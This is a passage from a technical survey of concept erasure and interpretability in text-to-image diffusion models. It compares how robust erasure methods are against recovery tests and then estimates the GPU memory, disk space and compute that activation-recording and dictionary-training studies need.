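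| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Picture begun by original model | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
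| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. The other tests show avoidance for UCE and both versions of ESD, which contradicts the early claim that ESD's removal was permanent. Gradient ascent is the clearest case of destruction. The task-vector method gave mostly similar results, but a model edited with it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. STEREO resisted inputs found by search, but the edited model often completed a picture that the original model had begun. In some cases, added randomness brought back a church when inputs found by search had failed to, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another.

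The replacements fit this division. As the edit became stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to replace the removed concept with one neighbouring concept, as if the prompt still pointed to the right area but the concept was missing. ESD produced a more varied mixture, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can also lead to a consistent replacement.

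The methods that came closest to destroying the target concept also did the most damage to other concepts. Unrelated concepts were recognizable in only 52% to 60% of their pictures, compared with 70% to 75% for the other methods, and the researchers report that related concepts were also affected more. This makes the recovery tests harder to interpret, because a generally damaged model would do badly on all of them too. It's also unclear how much should disappear. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also affect the related style of Edvard Munch, and conclude that no current method offers that degree of control.

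The recovery tests can also wrongly suggest that a removed concept is still in the model. An input found by search or a half-finished picture may itself supply some of the missing content, as a long search over embeddings could for memorized images. To measure this effect, researchers would have to run the same tests on a model that never learned the concept.

Some methods are designed to avoid a concept rather than remove it from the model. Diff-QuickFix changes only the text encoder, so the U-Net keeps everything it learned about Van Gogh. SAeUron changes no weights. Cywiński and Deja found it robust to adversarial prompts, but when Cassano and colleagues tested it on objects, such prompts lowered the removal rate from 83.7% to 34.2%.

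*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that a prompt may look safe in an initial test but still produce the removed concept when the model starts from different, ordinary random noise.

### When suppression is enough, and how long it lasts

Defenders of these methods can reply that suppression is often all a developer needs. ESD-x, for example, is meant to stop an artist's name from producing that artist's style, and it can do so even if the network still encodes the style. Customers of a hosted service can change only their prompts, so they can't remove a feature block that the company applies during generation. The main drawbacks are then that some prompts may evade the block and that generation is slower. Cywiński and Deja measured a slowdown of 10%, while Xiahou and colleagues measured 73% on SDXL Turbo.

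A separate module that blocks a concept's features offers much weaker protection once the weights are published, because anyone who holds them can run the model without the module and get its original behaviour back. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* therefore builds the block into the network. Its method, BLOCK, replaces a layer between the text encoder and the main network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1 with a transcoder and disables the concept's features there, so the published model has no separate module to detach. This helps a developer who edits a model before its first release, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are already available in their original form.

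Changes to the weights may not last either. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that removed concepts can return when a model is later fine-tuned, even for an unrelated purpose. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which this happened with every method examined.

Li and colleagues propose SHACE, a more durable removal method. It identifies 30 cross-attention heads whose outputs change little during ordinary fine-tuning, then removes the concept without changing those heads' weights. Li and colleagues reason that later fine-tuning tends to preserve these heads, so a removal stored in them would interfere with that fine-tuning and be easier to reverse. After three kinds of fine-tuning, removed objects reappeared at rates of 2% to 6% with SHACE, compared with 6% to 24% with ESD.

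The control experiments only partly support this explanation. Without any protected heads, the rate rose from 0% to 34% after one kind of fine-tuning. Protecting either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads kept it at 4%. On a harder test with adversarial prompts, the rate was 16% for SHACE and 42% for the version with random heads, but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning (10% against 34%). Protecting some heads seems to make the removal last, while the choice of heads mainly affects how thorough it is at the start. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee that a concept stays removed if someone deliberately teaches it to the model again.

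### Choosing an internal test before the edit

Access to activations allows a more direct comparison of the model before and after an edit. Xiahou and colleagues used the SDXL Turbo autoencoders to list the 20 most active features for prompts with the concept and for prompts without it. If r is the share of each list that survives the edit, their overlap score is

```
score = ((1 − r_concept) + r_other) / 2
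```

A second score compares the average strengths of all features in the same way. UCE scored 0.57 and 0.53, ESD 0.76 and 0.73, and the researchers' own method, ConceptACP, 0.90 and 0.96.

A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because a model scores 0.5 if the edit left it unchanged (r = 1 in both cases) or if all its features changed (r = 0 in both). Reporting the two shares separately would distinguish these outcomes. A high score can also mislead. For parachutes, ESD scored 0.93 and 0.97, although its four-step pictures had become abstract and cartoonish.

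ConceptACP suppresses selected autoencoder features and trains a block to reproduce the result. Its scores are high because they largely measure what this training was designed to change. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may favour methods based on autoencoders.

Researchers therefore need to choose the layer, the measure and the threshold for success before the edit, and keep the test separate from the training signal. Otherwise they can easily pick whichever features happened to change. They also need to save the original activations. A linear probe trained on the original model may fail after an edit because the concept now lies along another direction, so they should also train a new probe on the edited model. Even if both probes fail on ordinary prompts, the concept may reappear with other inputs, so researchers should also record activations during the recovery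 tests.

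## Fitting the model and its activations into GPU memory

Recording activations before and after an edit takes memory for the model's weights, the recordings and often a dictionary of features. A graphics card (GPU) works quickly only on data in its own memory, and many consumer cards have 8 to 24 GB. FLUX.1's denoiser alone nearly fills a 24 GB card.

### Weights

The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Image models usually run at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a billion parameters need 2 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a billion parameters need 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits.

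The table applies this rule to the denoisers, without their text encoders. Black Forest Labs lists the sizes of the two current models, FLUX 3 Image Klein and Qwen-Image 2.1. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives 20 billion parameters for the first Qwen-Image. The Stable Diffusion sizes are the commonly quoted ones. The last column gives the smallest card (8, 12, 16 or 24 GB) that can hold the weights at each of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Card makers count a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes, about 7% more than a billion, so a 24 GB card holds 25.8 billion bytes.

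| Denoiser | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Smallest card (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.7 GB | 0.9 GB | 0.4 GB | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| SDXL | 2.6 | 5.2 GB | 2.6 GB | 1.3 GB | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.5 | 5.0 GB | 2.5 GB | 1.3 GB | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 | 16.2 GB | 8.1 GB | 4.1 GB | 16 / 8 / 8 |
| FLUX.1 | 11.9 | 23.8 GB | 11.9 GB | 6.0 GB | 24 / 12 / 8 |
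| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 5.6 | 11.2 GB | 5.6 GB | 2.8 GB | 12 / 8 / 8 |
| Qwen-Image 2.1 | 7 | 14.0 GB | 7.0 GB | 3.5 GB | 16 / 8 / 8 |
| Qwen-Image (first version) | 20 | 40.0 GB | 20.0 GB | 10.0 GB | none / 24 / 12 |

These card sizes are minimums. At 16 bits, FLUX.1 leaves only 2 GB of a 24 GB card for everything else, and its T5 text encoder alone needs almost 10 GB.

### Checking the 48 GB figure for FLUX.1

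Shabalin and colleagues report that FLUX.1's transformer and T5 together take 48 GB at 16 bits. Hugging Face's *Exploring Quantization Backends in Diffusers* (2025) gives smaller numbers for the parts of FLUX.1 dev:

```
main transformer        23.80 GB
T5 text encoder          9.52 GB
CLIP text encoder        0.25 GB
image decoder            0.17 GB

total                   33.74 GB   = 31.4 in units of 1,024³ bytes
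```

The total agrees with the 31.4 that Hugging Face measured on a GPU after loading the model. The transformer and T5 account for 33.3 GB of the 48 GB, leaving 14.7 GB unexplained.

Shabalin and colleagues give no breakdown, but they wrote their own version of the model for Google's TPU chips, and that version may have loaded more than FLUX.1 needs. The full T5 has about 11 billion parameters across an encoder and a decoder, and FLUX.1 uses only the encoder. Loading both would take about 22 GB and bring the total to 46 GB. Loading only the encoder, but at 32 bits, would bring the total to 43 GB. A study on FLUX.1 should need about 34 GB for the weights at 16 bits.

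### Recorded activations

A FLUX.1 activation has 3,072 numbers, or 6,144 bytes at 16 bits. The memory for a recording therefore depends on how many positions, blocks and steps it covers:

```
one block, one step, 512 × 512 pixels       1,536 × 6,144 bytes               =  9.4 MB
all 57 blocks, 4 steps, 512 × 512           1,536 × 57 × 4 × 6,144 bytes      =  2.2 GB
all 57 blocks, 50 steps, 1,024 × 1,024      4,608 × 57 × 50 × 6,144 bytes     = 80.7 GB
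```

Hooking a single block keeps the recording small, but the researcher has to choose the block in advance or repeat the run for each block. The hook can also copy each activation to the computer's main memory as soon as the layer produces it. Shabalin and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their code and found that it did not slow the work down.

### Attention tables that the software never stores

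An attention table grows with the square of the number of tokens. FLUX.1 has 24 attention heads, so the joint-attention table of one block at one step takes

```
512 × 512 pixels:        1,536² × 24 heads × 2 bytes = 113 MB
1,024 × 1,024 pixels:    4,608² × 24 heads × 2 bytes = 1.02 GB
```

Doubling the picture's width and height makes the attention table nine times as large, rather than sixteen, because the number of text tokens stays at 512. Storing the tables from all 57 blocks for a single step would take 58 GB for the larger picture.

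Ordinary image generation avoids this cost with a fused attention kernel, a GPU program that combines the steps of attention and never writes out the whole table. For each query q, it goes through the keys and values in small tiles:

```
m = −∞,  total = 0,  out = 0

for each tile of keys K and values V:
    s     = q·Kᵀ / √d
    m_new = max(m, largest entry of s)
    total = total·exp(m − m_new) + Σ exp(s − m_new)
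    out   = out·exp(m − m_new) + exp(s − m_new)·V
    m     = m_new

output = out / total
```

Rescaling by exp(m − m_new) makes the result equal to ordinary softmax attention, apart from rounding. But the kernel discards the scores s after each tile, so a hook on the layer receives the output but not the attention weights. To read the attention weights, a researcher has to intercept the queries and keys and compute the softmax with ordinary operations.

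Mazur and colleagues had to replace the fused attention kernel with an explicit calculation because their attribution graphs need the attention tables of 16 blocks. These tables take 1.8 GB at 512 × 512 pixels and would take 16 GB at 1,024 × 1,024. The explicit calculation adds numbers in a different order from the fused kernel, so the 16-bit results differ slightly, and they store the difference as a correction. Small errors remained. When they ran their linearized version of the network at the first of four steps, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 to the originals. When they ran it at the last step, the difference practically vanished because no later steps could amplify it. Researchers who replace the fused kernel should therefore use the same attention code for the unedited picture, or rounding could account for part of the apparent effect of an edit.

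Many studies need only a small part of the table. For one word in a 1,024 × 1,024 picture, the column of weights from the image positions takes 0.2 MB. Each image position has its own softmax, so the code can process 256 positions at a time, keep the column for the word and discard the rest. This needs 57 MB instead of 1 GB but is somewhat slower. ConceptAttention avoids most of the problem because it compares the outputs of attention, which a fused kernel does return.

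### Training a dictionary next to the model

A dictionary needs several times more memory during training than afterwards. Mazur and colleagues' transcoders have 304 million parameters each, nearly all of them in two matrices of 49,152 × 3,072. They trained them with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. At 32 bits per number, this gives

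```
weights                  4 bytes
gradients                4 bytes
two running averages     8 bytes

per parameter           16 bytes

one transcoder          16 × 304 million  =   4.9 GB
six transcoders                               29 GB
32 transcoders                               156 GB
FLUX.1, all parts, 16 bits                    34 GB
```

The researchers used an 80 GB H100, a data-centre GPU. All 32 transcoders would need almost twice its memory. Even with every number stored at 16 bits, they would take 78 GB and leave no room for FLUX.1. The researchers therefore trained at most six at a time, the image and text transcoders of three blocks. Together with FLUX.1, these take about 63 GB. An 80 GB card holds about 86 billion bytes, so about 23 GB remains, and the training batches use some of that. A batch of 4,096 activations produces 4,096 × 49,152 feature strengths, which take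 0.8 GB at 32 bits, and training needs several arrays of that size.

Training the transcoders in groups doesn't affect the features they learn, because each transcoder has its own loss and optimizer. But FLUX.1 has to generate the activations again for every group.

Each transcoder also needs memory for a buffer of up to a million pairs of MLP inputs and outputs, from which it draws its training batches. A full buffer takes 12.3 GB at 16 bits and six would take 74 GB, so with a model this large they belong in main memory. By comparison, an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo with 5,120 features has only about 13 million parameters and needs 0.2 GB to train, which fits on any card in the table.

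### Gradients through a frozen model

Some experiments need gradients even though the model's weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues, for instance, moved objects in generated images by gradient descent on the activations. When a loss depends on the finished picture, gradients have to pass back through the denoiser. During ordinary generation, the software can discard a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but to compute gradients it has to keep many of them in memory for the backward pass.

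By a rough count, FLUX.1 stores about 16 vectors of length 3,072 for each token in each block for use in the backward pass. For one step at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, these take up about 26 GB, more than the denoiser's weights. Gradient checkpointing reduces this by keeping only the input to each block, 1.6 GB in total, and recomputing the rest one block at a time during the backward pass. The extra forward computation makes a training step about a third slower, assuming a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one.

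Checkpointing runs each checkpointed block twice, so a hook that appends activations to a list stores every one twice. A hook that adds random noise has to use the same noise both times, or the gradients will be computed from different activations than the ones the researcher measured.

Fine-tuning a whole model takes far more memory than running it. At 16 bytes per parameter, FLUX.1 would take 190 GB and Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take 14 GB, not counting activations. This is one reason to develop methods that edit weights, such as concept removal, on the older model.

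### Unloading the text encoder and offloading the rest

The simplest way to save memory is to encode all the prompts first and then remove the text encoder from the GPU. For FLUX.1 this frees 9.5 GB. Each encoded prompt takes only 4.2 MB, because T5 returns 512 vectors of 4,096 numbers. The denoiser still receives the same input. The method doesn't suit experiments that edit the text encoder, as Diff-QuickFix does, because every edit would require encoding the prompts again.

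Offloading extends this idea to the rest of the model by keeping weights in main memory until the GPU needs them. Hugging Face's *Reduce memory usage* describes several versions. Model offloading moves whole components, so the denoiser stays on the GPU for all its steps while the text encoders and image decoder stay in main memory. This is fairly fast, but the GPU must still hold the entire denoiser. Sequential offloading moves small parts of a component back and forth at every step, which saves the most memory but is extremely slow.

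Group offloading moves several layers together and can load the next group while the current one is running. This can require twice the model's size in main memory. It also works less well for images than for video, according to Hugging Face's *Compiling and offloading quantized models*, because the GPU often finishes computing before the next weights arrive.

Offloading is useful for interpretability work because it leaves the weights unchanged. A 16-bit model performs the same calculation wherever its weights are stored between uses, so activations recorded with and without offloading are comparable. However, the software installs its own hooks to move the weights, and Hugging Face warns that components may not move correctly when run outside the usual pipeline. A researcher who calls the denoiser directly should check for this.

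### Smaller pictures and partial models

Shabalin and colleagues used 256 × 256 images because of limited resources. At that size, FLUX.1 has 256 image tokens, and an attention table takes 28 MB. Lower resolution reduces the memory for activations and attention but not for weights. Each token also covers a larger share of the scene, so a feature for a small detail, such as an earring, can appear at fewer positions. A finding at 256 pixels therefore needs checking at the resolution people normally use.

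Using fewer text tokens also saves memory, though less. Most of the 512 text positions in Mazur and colleagues' recordings were padding, and Hugging Face's example for FLUX.1 schnell limits the text to 256 tokens. But shortening the padding could affect the results, because image models sometimes use tokens that carry no words, such as the template tokens in Qwen-Image and the padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

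A study that only records activations can load just part of the model. Shabalin and colleagues mainly studied a block that they say is halfway through FLUX.1's parameters. Later blocks don't affect the recording within a single denoising step, so a researcher could load only the first half of the denoiser, which takes about 12 GB at 16 bits. For later noise levels, the researcher could add noise to existing pictures, as Huang and colleagues did, instead of generating them. Testing a feature by steering still requires the whole model, because half a denoiser can't produce a picture.

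### What quantization saves and costs

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one scaling factor, and each weight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7:

```
scaling factor = largest weight / 7 = 0.80 / 7 = 0.114

 0.80  →   7  →   0.800
 0.31  →   3  →   0.343
−0.12  →  −1  →  −0.114
```

NF4, the 4-bit format that Shabalin and colleagues used, places its 16 values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. When a layer runs, the software converts that layer's weights back to 16 bits. The activations stay at 16 bits, so quantization does not shrink recordings or attention tables.

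Hugging Face measured the effect on FLUX.1 dev by generating a 1,024 × 1,024 image in 50 steps on an H100. In the 8-bit and 4-bit rows, the bitsandbytes library quantizes both the transformer and T5. In the FP8 rows, only the transformer's weights are stored in 8 bits. Memory is in gigabytes as GPU makers count them.

| Setting | After loading | Peak | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 31.4 | 36.2 | 12 s |
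| 8-bit | 19.3 | 24.4 | 27 s |
| 8-bit, model offloading | 19.2 | 23.4 | 27 s |
| 4-bit | 12.6 | 17.3 | 12 s |
| 4-bit, model offloading | 12.4 | 12.4 | 17 s |
| FP8 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 13 s |
| FP8, group offloading | 9.3 | 14.2 | 58 s |

The 8-bit version is slightly too large for a 24 GB card, and with offloading it leaves almost no memory for an experiment. The 4-bit version is more practical because it leaves nearly 7 GB free on a 24 GB card and fits on a 16 GB card with offloading.

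Loading the 4-bit version took 12.6 GB of memory, more than the 8 GB or so expected from the parameter count. The format also stores scaling factors, and the measurement is the most memory the software had reserved at any point, which can include temporary space for loading. With model offloading, the peak never rose above the level after loading, so generation itself may need less than 12.4 GB.

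The speed of 4-bit models depends heavily on the software. Two other libraries took 109 seconds to generate the same picture. Compiling the model cut this to 6 seconds for one of them, after nearly five minutes of preparation, but Hugging Face notes that compilation can slightly change the picture. The format can also depend on the card. Hugging Face's *Bringing Nunchaku 4-bit Diffusion Inference to Diffusers* describes 4-bit models in the NVFP4 format that run only on Nvidia's Blackwell cards, such as the RTX 50 series, while older cards need an INT4 version. Two laboratories that both report using "the 4-bit model" may therefore have run different weights.

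### Whether features survive at 4 bits

Rounding the weights changes the activations, and may change them enough to alter which features an interpretability study finds. Hugging Face compared finished pictures and found that differences at 8 bits were often subtle, while those at 4 bits could be more noticeable. Similar pictures are only indirect evidence that the features are unchanged, because different activations can produce nearly the same picture.

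Shabalin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a 4-bit version of FLUX.1. Some of the resulting features steered the model's images, so this kind of research is possible with 4-bit weights. They did not compare these dictionaries with ones from the 16-bit model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same features would appear at 16 bits or have the same effects.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo at 4 bits on a 24 GB A10G. At 16 bits, the denoiser and T5 text encoder would have filled the card's memory. They trained a dictionary on about 1,500 encoded prompts, with a fixed set of features for each concept, such as blond hair or holding a coffee. In the more than 50 pictures they inspected, swapping the hair colour features always changed the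 hair, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. This is weak evidence about how quantization affects the inside of the denoiser, because the dictionary describes the text encoder's output and not the denoiser's activations.

Offloading lets the 16-bit model run on the same card, though more slowly, so a researcher can compare the two versions directly. The researcher would give both versions the same encoded prompt, latent and timestep, record the activations of one block, and pass both sets through the same dictionary. They would compare single steps first, because small differences add up over a full run and could lead the two versions to produce different images. The overlap between the active features would show how well the dictionary transfers. Steering both versions with the same feature would show whether that feature's effect transfers too.

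## What published studies cost and what one consumer card can do

A model that fits on a graphics card can still run too slowly to study there, or produce more activations than the computer can store. Three of the dictionary studies described earlier report how long their work took. Cywiński and Deja trained SAeUron's two autoencoders on a single RTX A5000, a workstation card with 24 GB of memory. The other two studies used data-centre cards: Yeung and colleagues used eight A100s for ReSAE's dictionaries, and Mazur and colleagues trained their FLUX.1 transcoders on an H100. A GPU-hour is one card running for one hour.

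| Work | Card | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron: dictionary for objects | RTX A5000 | 27 h 40 min |
| SAeUron: dictionary for styles | RTX A5000 | 59 h 1 min |
| ReSAE: generating 52,500 pictures and recording activations | A100 | about 11 GPU-hours |
| ReSAE: fitting the linear predictions | A100 | under 1 GPU-hour |
| ReSAE: training all dictionaries | A100 | about 672 GPU-hours |
| ReSAE: prompt switches, steering and a second model | H200 | about 13 GPU-hours |
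| FLUX.1: up to six transcoders | H100 | about 10 hours |
| FLUX.1: one attribution graph | H100 | about 40 minutes |

The cards differ in speed, so these times aren't directly comparable. SAeUron's style dictionary took twice as long as its object dictionary because training went through the data ten times instead of five. If both used all of the roughly one billion recorded activation vectors (81,600 pictures × 50 steps × 256 positions), the A5000 processed about 50,000 vectors per second in each case.

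SAeUron's times also don't include generating the pictures. Yeung and colleagues generated 52,500 pictures in 11 hours, or about 0.75 seconds each. At that rate, SAeUron's 81,600 pictures would take another 17 hours on an A100.

The same rate gives rough estimates for methods that need no dictionary. The 100 pictures in the DAAM test would take little more than a minute to generate, although recording the attention weights adds some time. Chen and colleagues' 1,000 pictures for linear probes, at 15 steps each, would take about four minutes, and their probes are small enough to train quickly. Causal tracing takes longer because it needs a new picture for every layer. Restoring each of the 70 U-Net layers for 560 style prompts requires 39,200 pictures, which would take about eight hours on an A100.

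### One run and a whole project

Training dictionaries took about 96% of ReSAE's computing time. The 672 hours cover every configuration in the paper, and one comparison alone includes 14 dictionaries, so each dictionary took at most 48 hours on average. A researcher who wanted only one could therefore train it in a small fraction of the total time.

The sweep did affect the conclusions, however. With 1,920 features, ReSAE beat the dictionary trained on raw trajectories by 19 percentage points at finding a prompt switch. With 15,360 features, the lead was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Testing just one of these sizes could have shown either a large advantage or no clear advantage.

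For the FLUX.1 transcoders, the main set of 32 needed six groups, or up to 60 hours. Comparing transcoders with sparse autoencoders involved 36 dictionaries, some of which may belong to the main set, and testing the time input involved another 12. At the same rate, these would take up to 80 hours. The roughly 150 graphs from the exploratory search would take about 100 hours. To judge the results, annotators labelled 4,099 items, 1,524 of them three times, for a total of 7,147 judgments. At an assumed ten seconds each, that is about 20 hours.

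Testing can also require far more pictures than training. In D-Scope's benchmark, Xu and colleagues tried 1,000 edits at ten strengths, with 15 dictionaries, two kinds of query and three models, which comes to as many as 900,000 pictures per random seed. Two of the three models generate a picture in one step, which makes a benchmark of this size more practical.

Rental prices differ between providers and change often, so a budget in GPU-hours stays useful for longer than one in dollars. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, recording ReSAE's activations would cost $22 and training all its dictionaries about $1,340.

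### Disk space

The size of a recording is a simple product:

```
bytes = pictures × steps × positions × channels × bytes per number

ReSAE, six steps:  52,500 × 6 × 64 × 1,280 × 2 = 51.6 billion bytes = 48 GiB
```

Keeping every step would have taken 409 GiB (one GiB is 1,024³ bytes). That figure matches 51 network calls per picture instead of 50, probably because the PNDM sampler makes one extra call.

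The next table applies the formula to other studies. It shows the space needed to keep all the training data at 16 bits, whether or not the researchers did so.

| Recording | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE, six steps | 20 million | 1,280 | 0.05 TB |
| ReSAE, all steps | 171 million | 1,280 | 0.44 TB |
| D-Scope, one layer | 410 million | 1,152 | 0.94 TB |
| SDXL Turbo, one block | 384 million | 1,280 | 0.98 TB |
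| SAeUron, one block | 1.04 billion | 1,280 | 2.7 TB |
| FLUX.1, one image transcoder | 256 million pairs | 6,144 | 3.1 TB |

Processed copies of recorded activations can take more space than the originals. ReSAE's training inputs take about 92 GiB for each version of the method, almost twice the 48 GiB of recorded activations. That size matches 3.2 million trajectories stored at 32 bits. Converting each batch during training would avoid the extra copy but add some computation.

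### Storing or regenerating

Storing activations saves computation when training uses them many times. Yeung and colleagues trained each dictionary with 30 passes through their data. Regenerating the images for each pass would take about 330 A100-hours, while storing the activations takes 52 GB of disk.

Mazur and colleagues trained their image transcoders on each recorded pair about once. Storing the data for all 32 transcoders would have taken about 75 TB, so they filled a buffer with a million pairs, trained on it, emptied it and generated new pictures to refill it. Each picture gives 4,096 image pairs over four steps, so 244 pictures fill the buffer, and 256 refills need about 62,500 pictures.

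The time this took can be estimated from Hugging Face's measurement of 12 seconds for a 50-step, 1,024 × 1,024 picture on an H100. A four-step picture at half the width and height has a third as many tokens and should take about 0.3 seconds. The 62,500 pictures would then take five to six hours, roughly half the training time for a group. Storing everything in one round would have saved the other five rounds, or less than 30 hours, but would have required 75 TB. Regenerating was the sensible choice, although it means each training batch comes from only 244 pictures, whereas a stored dataset lets a researcher mix activations from all of them.

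One compromise is to store only some image positions. Huang and colleagues trained on a random sixteenth of them, and their reconstructions improved. The same sampling would reduce SAeUron's 2.7 TB to about 170 GB. Neighbouring positions often have similar content, so sampling them usually loses less variety than using fewer pictures.

Storing activations at 8 bits would halve the space, but researchers would have to test whether features survive it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion*, compressed the stored noise they used to reconstruct real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rounding the noise to 8 bits made no measurable difference on 140 images, while reducing its dimensions clearly worsened the reconstructions. Activations often vary more in some directions than in others, unlike random noise, which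 has about the same spread in every direction. In FLUX.1's residual stream, a few dozen directions account for much of the variation, so coarse rounding could erase the weaker ones.

Researchers who delete the activations should still keep the prompts, settings and starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the noise takes 33 KB per picture at 16 bits. Storing the noise itself is more reliable than storing only the seed, because the same seed can produce different noise with other software or on another card.

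### A study for one 24 GB card

The following plan would take about two days on a 24 GB consumer card. Tinaz and colleagues left open why their early style edits failed. A style may be unable to take hold that early, or the features may have been mismatched between their separate dictionaries. Using a single dictionary for all steps can help separate these explanations.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
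| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 16 bits, 512 × 512 pixels, 50 steps |
| Layer | update of the block up.1.2, recorded in the prompted pass |
| Training prompts | 20,000, half of them naming one of 50 styles; 2,000 more for validation |
| Steps kept | six, evenly spaced |
| Dictionary | 5,120 features, 32 active at each position |
| Training | five passes; three sparsity levels, then two more training seeds at the chosen level |
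| Test | 10 styles, 20 new prompts, three starting noises |

The choice of layer follows Cywiński and Deja, who disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time in a fine-tuned version of this model. Disabling up.1.2 almost completely removed the style. The researcher should repeat this check on the original model with a few dozen pictures before recording anything.

For each style, the researcher uses the same score as SAeUron to pick one feature from the early activations and another from the middle ones. The two controls are the average difference between activations with and without the style, and a random direction. The researcher adds each of these four directions during the first, middle or last third of the run. All four have the same length and go through the same search over five strengths on separate calibration prompts, so the random direction has as many chances as the others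 to score well by luck.

Researchers should use one automatic measure to choose the edit strengths and a different one to score the test pictures. A person who doesn't know which direction produced each picture should then judge a sample. Researchers must decide what counts as a successful edit before the test.

If the feature picked from early activations applies the style early, poor matching probably explains the earlier failures. If neither feature nor the average difference works early, but all three clearly beat the random direction in the middle, timing is the better explanation. Tinaz and colleagues worked in different blocks, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about whether it applies to their findings.

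The hours below are estimates that assume the card takes 2.3 seconds per picture, three times as long as the A100s in the ReSAE study, and trains on 50,000 vectors per second, as the A5000 seems to have done. Training may go faster because this dictionary is a quarter the size of SAeUron's.

| Stage | Pictures | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 22,000 | 14 |
| Training five dictionaries | – | 4 |
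| Choosing features and strengths | 7,000 | 4.5 |
| Test, with unedited and directly prompted pictures | 7,860 | 5 |
| Repeating the test with features from the two extra training seeds | 7,200 | 4.5 |
| Total | 44,060 | 32 |

Adding 50% for mistakes brings the estimate to about 48 hours. The activations take up 87 GB, and the pictures, dictionaries and model weights bring the total to roughly 100 GB. Speed depends on the card, the software and the batch size, so the researcher should time 50 pictures first and rescale the table.

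The test has 200 combinations of style and prompt. If their results were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Results for the same style tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger. Adding more styles would reduce it more than adding more starting noises.

### Smaller cards and larger models

This plan also works on a card with 8 to 12 GB, since the model and the dictionary are small. The researcher would mainly have to generate fewer pictures at a time. If generation took twice as long, the total would rise from 32 to about 60 hours. Testing five styles instead of ten would save time and narrow the conclusion, but dropping the random direction would make the result much harder to interpret.

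Larger models need more disk space as well as more time. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the corresponding blocks of SDXL have 1,024 positions instead of 256, so the same number of pictures and steps would produce about 350 GB. For FLUX.1 schnell at 512 × 512 pixels, recording the image tokens of one block over all four steps would take about 550 GB. Keeping a random sixteenth of the positions would reduce this to 35 GB. FLUX.1 also needs the memory savings described earlier.

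### Which economies bias the results

One-step models save the most time but can't show how features change during denoising. Their dictionaries may also work less cleanly in other models. When Xu and colleagues used SANA-Sprint's dictionaries in the original SANA, edits still moved the target region towards the query but changed more of the surrounding picture than they did in SANA-Sprint.

Keeping too few steps has a similar effect. Yeung and colleagues measured the error from replacing each activation with the most recent stored one, rescaled to fit. The relative squared error was 5% when they stored every fifth step, 14% for every tenth and 41% for every twenty-fifth. Storing six of 50 steps is therefore a reasonable compromise for that layer, but storing two or three would miss much of the change.

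A narrow set of prompts limits what a dictionary can represent. Cywiński and Deja trained one on 25 of the benchmark's 50 styles. It removed the styles it was trained on in 99.8% of cases, but the other styles in only 51%. More pictures of the same few subjects would not fix this, so varied prompts are a better use of a small budget.

Results from one layer may not hold in the next. SAeUron's dictionaries for up.1.1 and up.1.2 had the same size and sparsity, but only the one for up.1.1 had dead features. A quick ablation of every block can help a researcher choose a layer, but a claim about the whole network requires repeating the main test in several layers.

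A single training seed can mislead, as a single starting noise can, because it may produce a feature that another run would not. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 dictionaries with one seed, and cite earlier work showing that dictionaries trained on the same data can learn different features. Retraining a small dictionary takes little compute because every run can reuse the stored activations.

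Other savings, such as encoding the prompts in advance or training several dictionaries on the same batches, do little or no harm. A study that only needs activations can also skip decoding the latents into pictures.

Some savings are safe only in certain parts of the network. FLUX.1's text-stream transcoders needed the timestep as an input, but it made almost no difference to the image transcoders in the two blocks that Mazur and colleagues tested.

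### Reusing published dictionaries

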